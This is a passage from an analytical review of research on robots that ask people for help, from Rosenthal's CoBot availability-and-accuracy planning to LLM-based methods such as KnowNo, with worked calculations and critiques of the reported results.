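If someone has an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9, the robot gets a correct answer 63 percent of the time, a wrong one 7 percent of the time and no answer otherwise. It can therefore give less weight to replies from people who are often wrong. In 2010, CoBot made the same allowance for an imprecise click no matter who answered. In the model, asking the same person again does not produce a new reading, as it would with a noisy sensor. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action other than asking.

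### A worked example

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the model on a small problem with five states. The robot starts in state 1 and chooses action B or C. Action B takes it to state 2 with probability 0.75 and to state 3 with probability 0.25, and action C reverses these probabilities. The robot then chooses B or C again. In state 2, C earns 10 points and B loses 10, and these rewards are swapped in state 3. The robot does not know which of the two states it has reached, but a person in each state can tell it, and each answer deducts 1 point. In one version, both people always answer correctly, and the probability that a person is available is 0.7 in state 2 and 0.4 in state 3.

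The following expected rewards are a calculation from those inputs, not results that the paper reports. If the robot never asks, it assumes that it has reached the likelier state and is right three times out of four, which gives 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. If it asks, each answer is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and without an answer it again assumes the likelier state:

B, then ask: 0.625 × 9 + (0.225 − 0.15) × 10 = 6.375

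C, then ask: 0.475 × 9 + (0.45 − 0.075) × 10 = 8.025

The first number in each line is the chance of an answer. The numbers in parentheses are the chances that the robot gets no answer and assumes the right or the wrong state.

So the robot does better by heading toward the person who is less likely to answer, because after action C it will assume it is in state 3 even without an answer. An answer changes what it does only if it is in state 2, where the person usually replies. A planner that looked only for the most available person would choose B.

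### Learning who helps

Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, lets a newly installed robot estimate people's availability and accuracy while it works. The robot sometimes acts at random to explore and otherwise follows its current best plan. When it gets a reply, it raises its availability estimate for the person at each location where it might be, in proportion to the probability it assigns to that location. When it gets no reply, it lowers the estimates in the same way. It estimates accuracy by comparing people's answers with those location probabilities. It computes a new plan only if a statistical test shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the replies no longer fit the old estimates.

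Because the robot may be wrong about where it is, it can attribute a missing response to the wrong person. An empty office counts partly against a neighbor who always answers, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's estimates of people's availability may never reach the true values.

On the five-state problem, the availability estimates were close, at 67 and 41 percent against true values of 70 and 40 percent. The robot recomputed its plan 20 to 30 times, or 30 to 40 times when it also learned accuracy, while earlier methods needed at least a thousand recalculations on problems of similar size. This makes the method practical to compute, but learning took 1,000 to 2,000 runs. CoBot-2 completed 140 tasks in its two-week deployment, and at that pace 1,000 runs would take about 14 weeks. A real building also has far more than the two people in this problem.

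LM-HOP's rewards are less impressive. A robot that only explored averaged −0.215, LM-HOP averaged 3.021, and a robot that always followed its current best plan (exploit-only) averaged 4.742. A robot that knew the true values from the start averaged 5.577. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that LM-HOP earns "consistently higher reward" than both alternatives, which is wrong for exploit-only. They prefer LM-HOP because exploit-only did very badly when it started on the path with lower availability and well otherwise. It may be reasonable to accept a lower average for steadier results, but they give no measure of how steady the results were.

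A robot that never asks earns 5 on average, whoever is available. If the reported averages count rewards in the same way, both LM-HOP and exploit-only did worse than that. The paper does not specify the availabilities and accuracies behind its averages, so the 5.577 is not directly comparable with the 8.025 calculated above.

The printed algorithm also has the robot act at random increasingly often. This is presumably a misprint, because such a robot would soon earn about as little as the one that only explored.

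### The cost of an unanswered request

Rosenthal and colleagues assign no penalty to an unanswered request because they assume that it bothers nobody, which lets the robot take more chances on people who may not reply. That assumption holds for an empty office. But on 52 visits in the office study, the door was open and the robot still got no help, and someone may have looked up from their work and ignored it. The robot also spends time driving to the door and waiting, and whoever booked the errand waits too.

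In the five-state problem, a penalty of 1 per request would lower the values of the two plans that involve asking to 6 and 7.5. Action C would still be best, and asking would still be better than not asking. If the penalty were above 3.5 per request, the robot should stop asking. Assuming no penalty therefore does little harm when the true penalty is small, but it would make a robot in a real building more likely to try many doors.

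### Choosing a route and waiting at the elevator

The same model can be used to choose a route. Rosenthal and colleagues represented part of their building as a network of 60 points, including 37 offices, with availabilities from the office study. Each move succeeded 90 percent of the time, each answer carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the laboratory earned a reward of 100. The planner chose a longer route instead of the shortest one because the longer route passed more people who were likely to be available. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that this increases the number of successful trips, but they give no success rates or travel times for the two routes, so the benefit remains a prediction.

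To use the elevator, CoBot needs a person to be there. In 2012 Rosenthal and Veloso designed an algorithm that first sends the robot to wait at the elevator, as most respondents in their 50-person survey preferred. If no one helps, it looks for someone in an office. It compares offices by weighing the drive there, the interruption to the occupant and the trip back with them, allowing for the chance that they are out or unwilling. Willingness depends on how busy they are and on how often and how recently the robot has asked them. The algorithm adds a penalty for the chance that the helper will arrive to find somebody already at the elevator. Working out every possible sequence of refusals would take too long, so the robot picks the best single office and replans if that fails.

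Rosenthal and Veloso used the ski rental problem to decide how long CoBot should wait for help before searching the offices. In that problem, someone who doesn't know how long they will ski must choose between renting and buying skis. A safe rule is to rent until the fees equal the purchase price. For CoBot, this means waiting about as long as a search should take, so that waiting and searching together take at most about twice the expected search time.

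The simulation had 28 offices and two floors. Someone came to the elevator every 5 minutes on average on the busier floor and every 10 minutes on the quieter one. A robot that only waited there took that long on average to find help, while one that went straight to the offices almost always took under three minutes. The new algorithm took longer than going straight to the offices but less time than waiting. It made half as many office visits as the robot that went straight to them on the busier floor, and 20 percent fewer on the quieter one.

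The simulated robot knew which offices were occupied, information CoBot could get from occupancy sensors in the real building. This removed the problem of closed doors, which caused most failures in the office study. The simulation assigned each person a random willingness to help, so it did not test whether the robot could predict who would agree.

Rosenthal and Veloso first had the real robot, CoBot, wait for help without going to look for it. CoBot completed 66 tasks that involved more than one floor. Its average wait was only one minute, partly because curious people were following it around. These are probably the same tasks as in CoBot-2's two-week deployment, which included 62 minutes of waiting at the elevator. Rosenthal and Veloso introduced the new algorithm after the novelty had worn off, and CoBot then waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to look for help.

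The paper compares those 190 seconds favorably with the 5 to 10 minutes expected if the robot only waited. But the 190 seconds cover only the wait before the robot left, and it then had to reach an office, persuade someone and return. If the search took about as long as the wait, as the ski rental rule assumes, the total would be a little over six minutes. That is longer than the expected wait on the busier floor but shorter than on the quieter one. The deployment shows that the robot could carry out the plan, but not how much time the plan saved.

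### Separating the person from the moment

Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, criticized Rosenthal's model for attributing all differences in people's responses to "availability". The criticism is fair for the HOP-POMDP but less so for the elevator algorithm, which considered how busy people were and how often the robot had asked them for help.

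Nanavati and colleagues estimated these effects from data. In an online game set in an office, 140 people did timed tasks while a robot occasionally asked them to lead it to a room. The chance of help was 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), where

*f* = *h* + *c*₁ + *c*₂*b* + *c*₃*bρ*.

Here *h* is a person's underlying helpfulness, *b* is how busy they are, *ρ* is how often the robot has recently asked, and the *c* terms are constants. With the fitted values, an average person helps about 49 percent of the time when free. At the highest level of busyness in the study, the rate falls to 7 percent if the robot asks in one of every five encounters, and to under 1 percent if it asks in every encounter.

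The robot does not know *h*, so it may ask someone partly to find out how helpful they are. Each request reduces the robot's reward by 0.2, whether or not the person helps. In a second study with 100 people, the full model earned an average reward of 2.74, compared with 1.80 for a version similar to the HOP-POMDP. It also received slightly more help while making fewer requests (7.8 compared with 10.4). The evidence comes from paid participants at a screen, where ignoring a robot may be easier than in a corridor. Simpler models also remained in use. *HARPS* (2021), for example, gives its human helper a single fixed availability and accuracy, both known in advance.

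### Robots run by language models

Later work returned to the robot's uncertainty. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented KnowNo, a method for robots that use a large language model to plan. The model lists possible next steps and scores each one. KnowNo keeps the steps that score above a cutoff, and the robot asks a person to choose if more than one remains. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the cutoff using examples with known answers (400 in the main experiments). If the user wants 85 percent success, the cutoff must be low enough to keep the right step in at least that share of cases.

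The method partly answers the objection about confident errors. A model that is often confidently wrong gives low scores to the right answers in the examples, which lowers the cutoff and leads to more questions. The robot can still be left with a single wrong option and act on it. The method does not identify when this happens, and it limits how often it happens only if new tasks resemble the examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is less plausible when a robot takes a series of steps. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by judging each series by its least confident step.

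In a sorting task with a real robot arm and a target of 75 percent, KnowNo succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent without help, but the robot asked for help in 92 percent of trials. The guarantee also requires a person who is present and answers faithfully, which in Rosenthal's terms means that availability and accuracy are both 1. KnowNo reduces the number of options it presents but does not account for the burden of interrupting someone.

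Several recent methods also consider mainly the robot when deciding whether to ask for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the planner so that it needs help less often. In *INSIGHT* (2025), uncertainty about individual pieces of the model's output triggers a request, while in *CollabVLA* (2025) the model itself outputs a yes-or-no signal to ask. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes being unsure what a person wants from being unable to do it, much as Rosenthal separated missing information from missing abilities. The robot asks a question in the first case and has the person take control of the arm in the second. In a cup-moving task, people had to intervene in 6 percent of steps, compared with 10 percent when they decided for themselves when to step in.

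Other methods model the helper in more detail. MICoBot, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, divides household chores between a robot and a person. A language model estimates from their conversation how likely the person is to agree to a task. The planner calculates a penalty for giving the person the task by multiplying the time they would need by a weight for human effort and dividing by that probability, so a 50 percent chance of agreement doubles the penalty. Rosenthal's method does the opposite, assigning a low penalty to asking a person who seldom replies. MICoBot also accounts for the person's travel time but not their accuracy, because it assumes that people can do every task perfectly. In *PACT* (2026), some prompts give a language model a profile of a person and a daily limit on questions, and have it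 decide whether to ask about that person's intentions.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, come closest to Rosenthal's combination of accuracy and cost. In their simulation, a robot that has failed at a task can act on its own diagnosis, consult another sensor or ask a person. The simulated person is right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3 even if the reply is useless. If *p* is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

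Act: 11 − 10*p*

Ask: 6 − 1.5*p*

so asking is better when *p* is below about 0.59. The six vision-language models they tested, which work from images and text, did not follow this rule. Their stated confidence bore no relation to whether they were right, and they asked about as often when a question cost four times as much. These were small open models, and larger ones may do better. Still, the result is a strong argument for basing the decision on a robot's measured accuracy, which also gives the best protection against confident errors.

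Some researchers have returned to having robots ask a supervisor for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot, without using a language model, to alert a remote operator while it explores tunnels. The robot learns from how much progress followed past interventions, and the researchers chose not to model whether the operator is willing to help. If nobody responds and the robot stays stuck, the training rewards the alert as correct, so the robot would not learn to ask less if the operator were often away.
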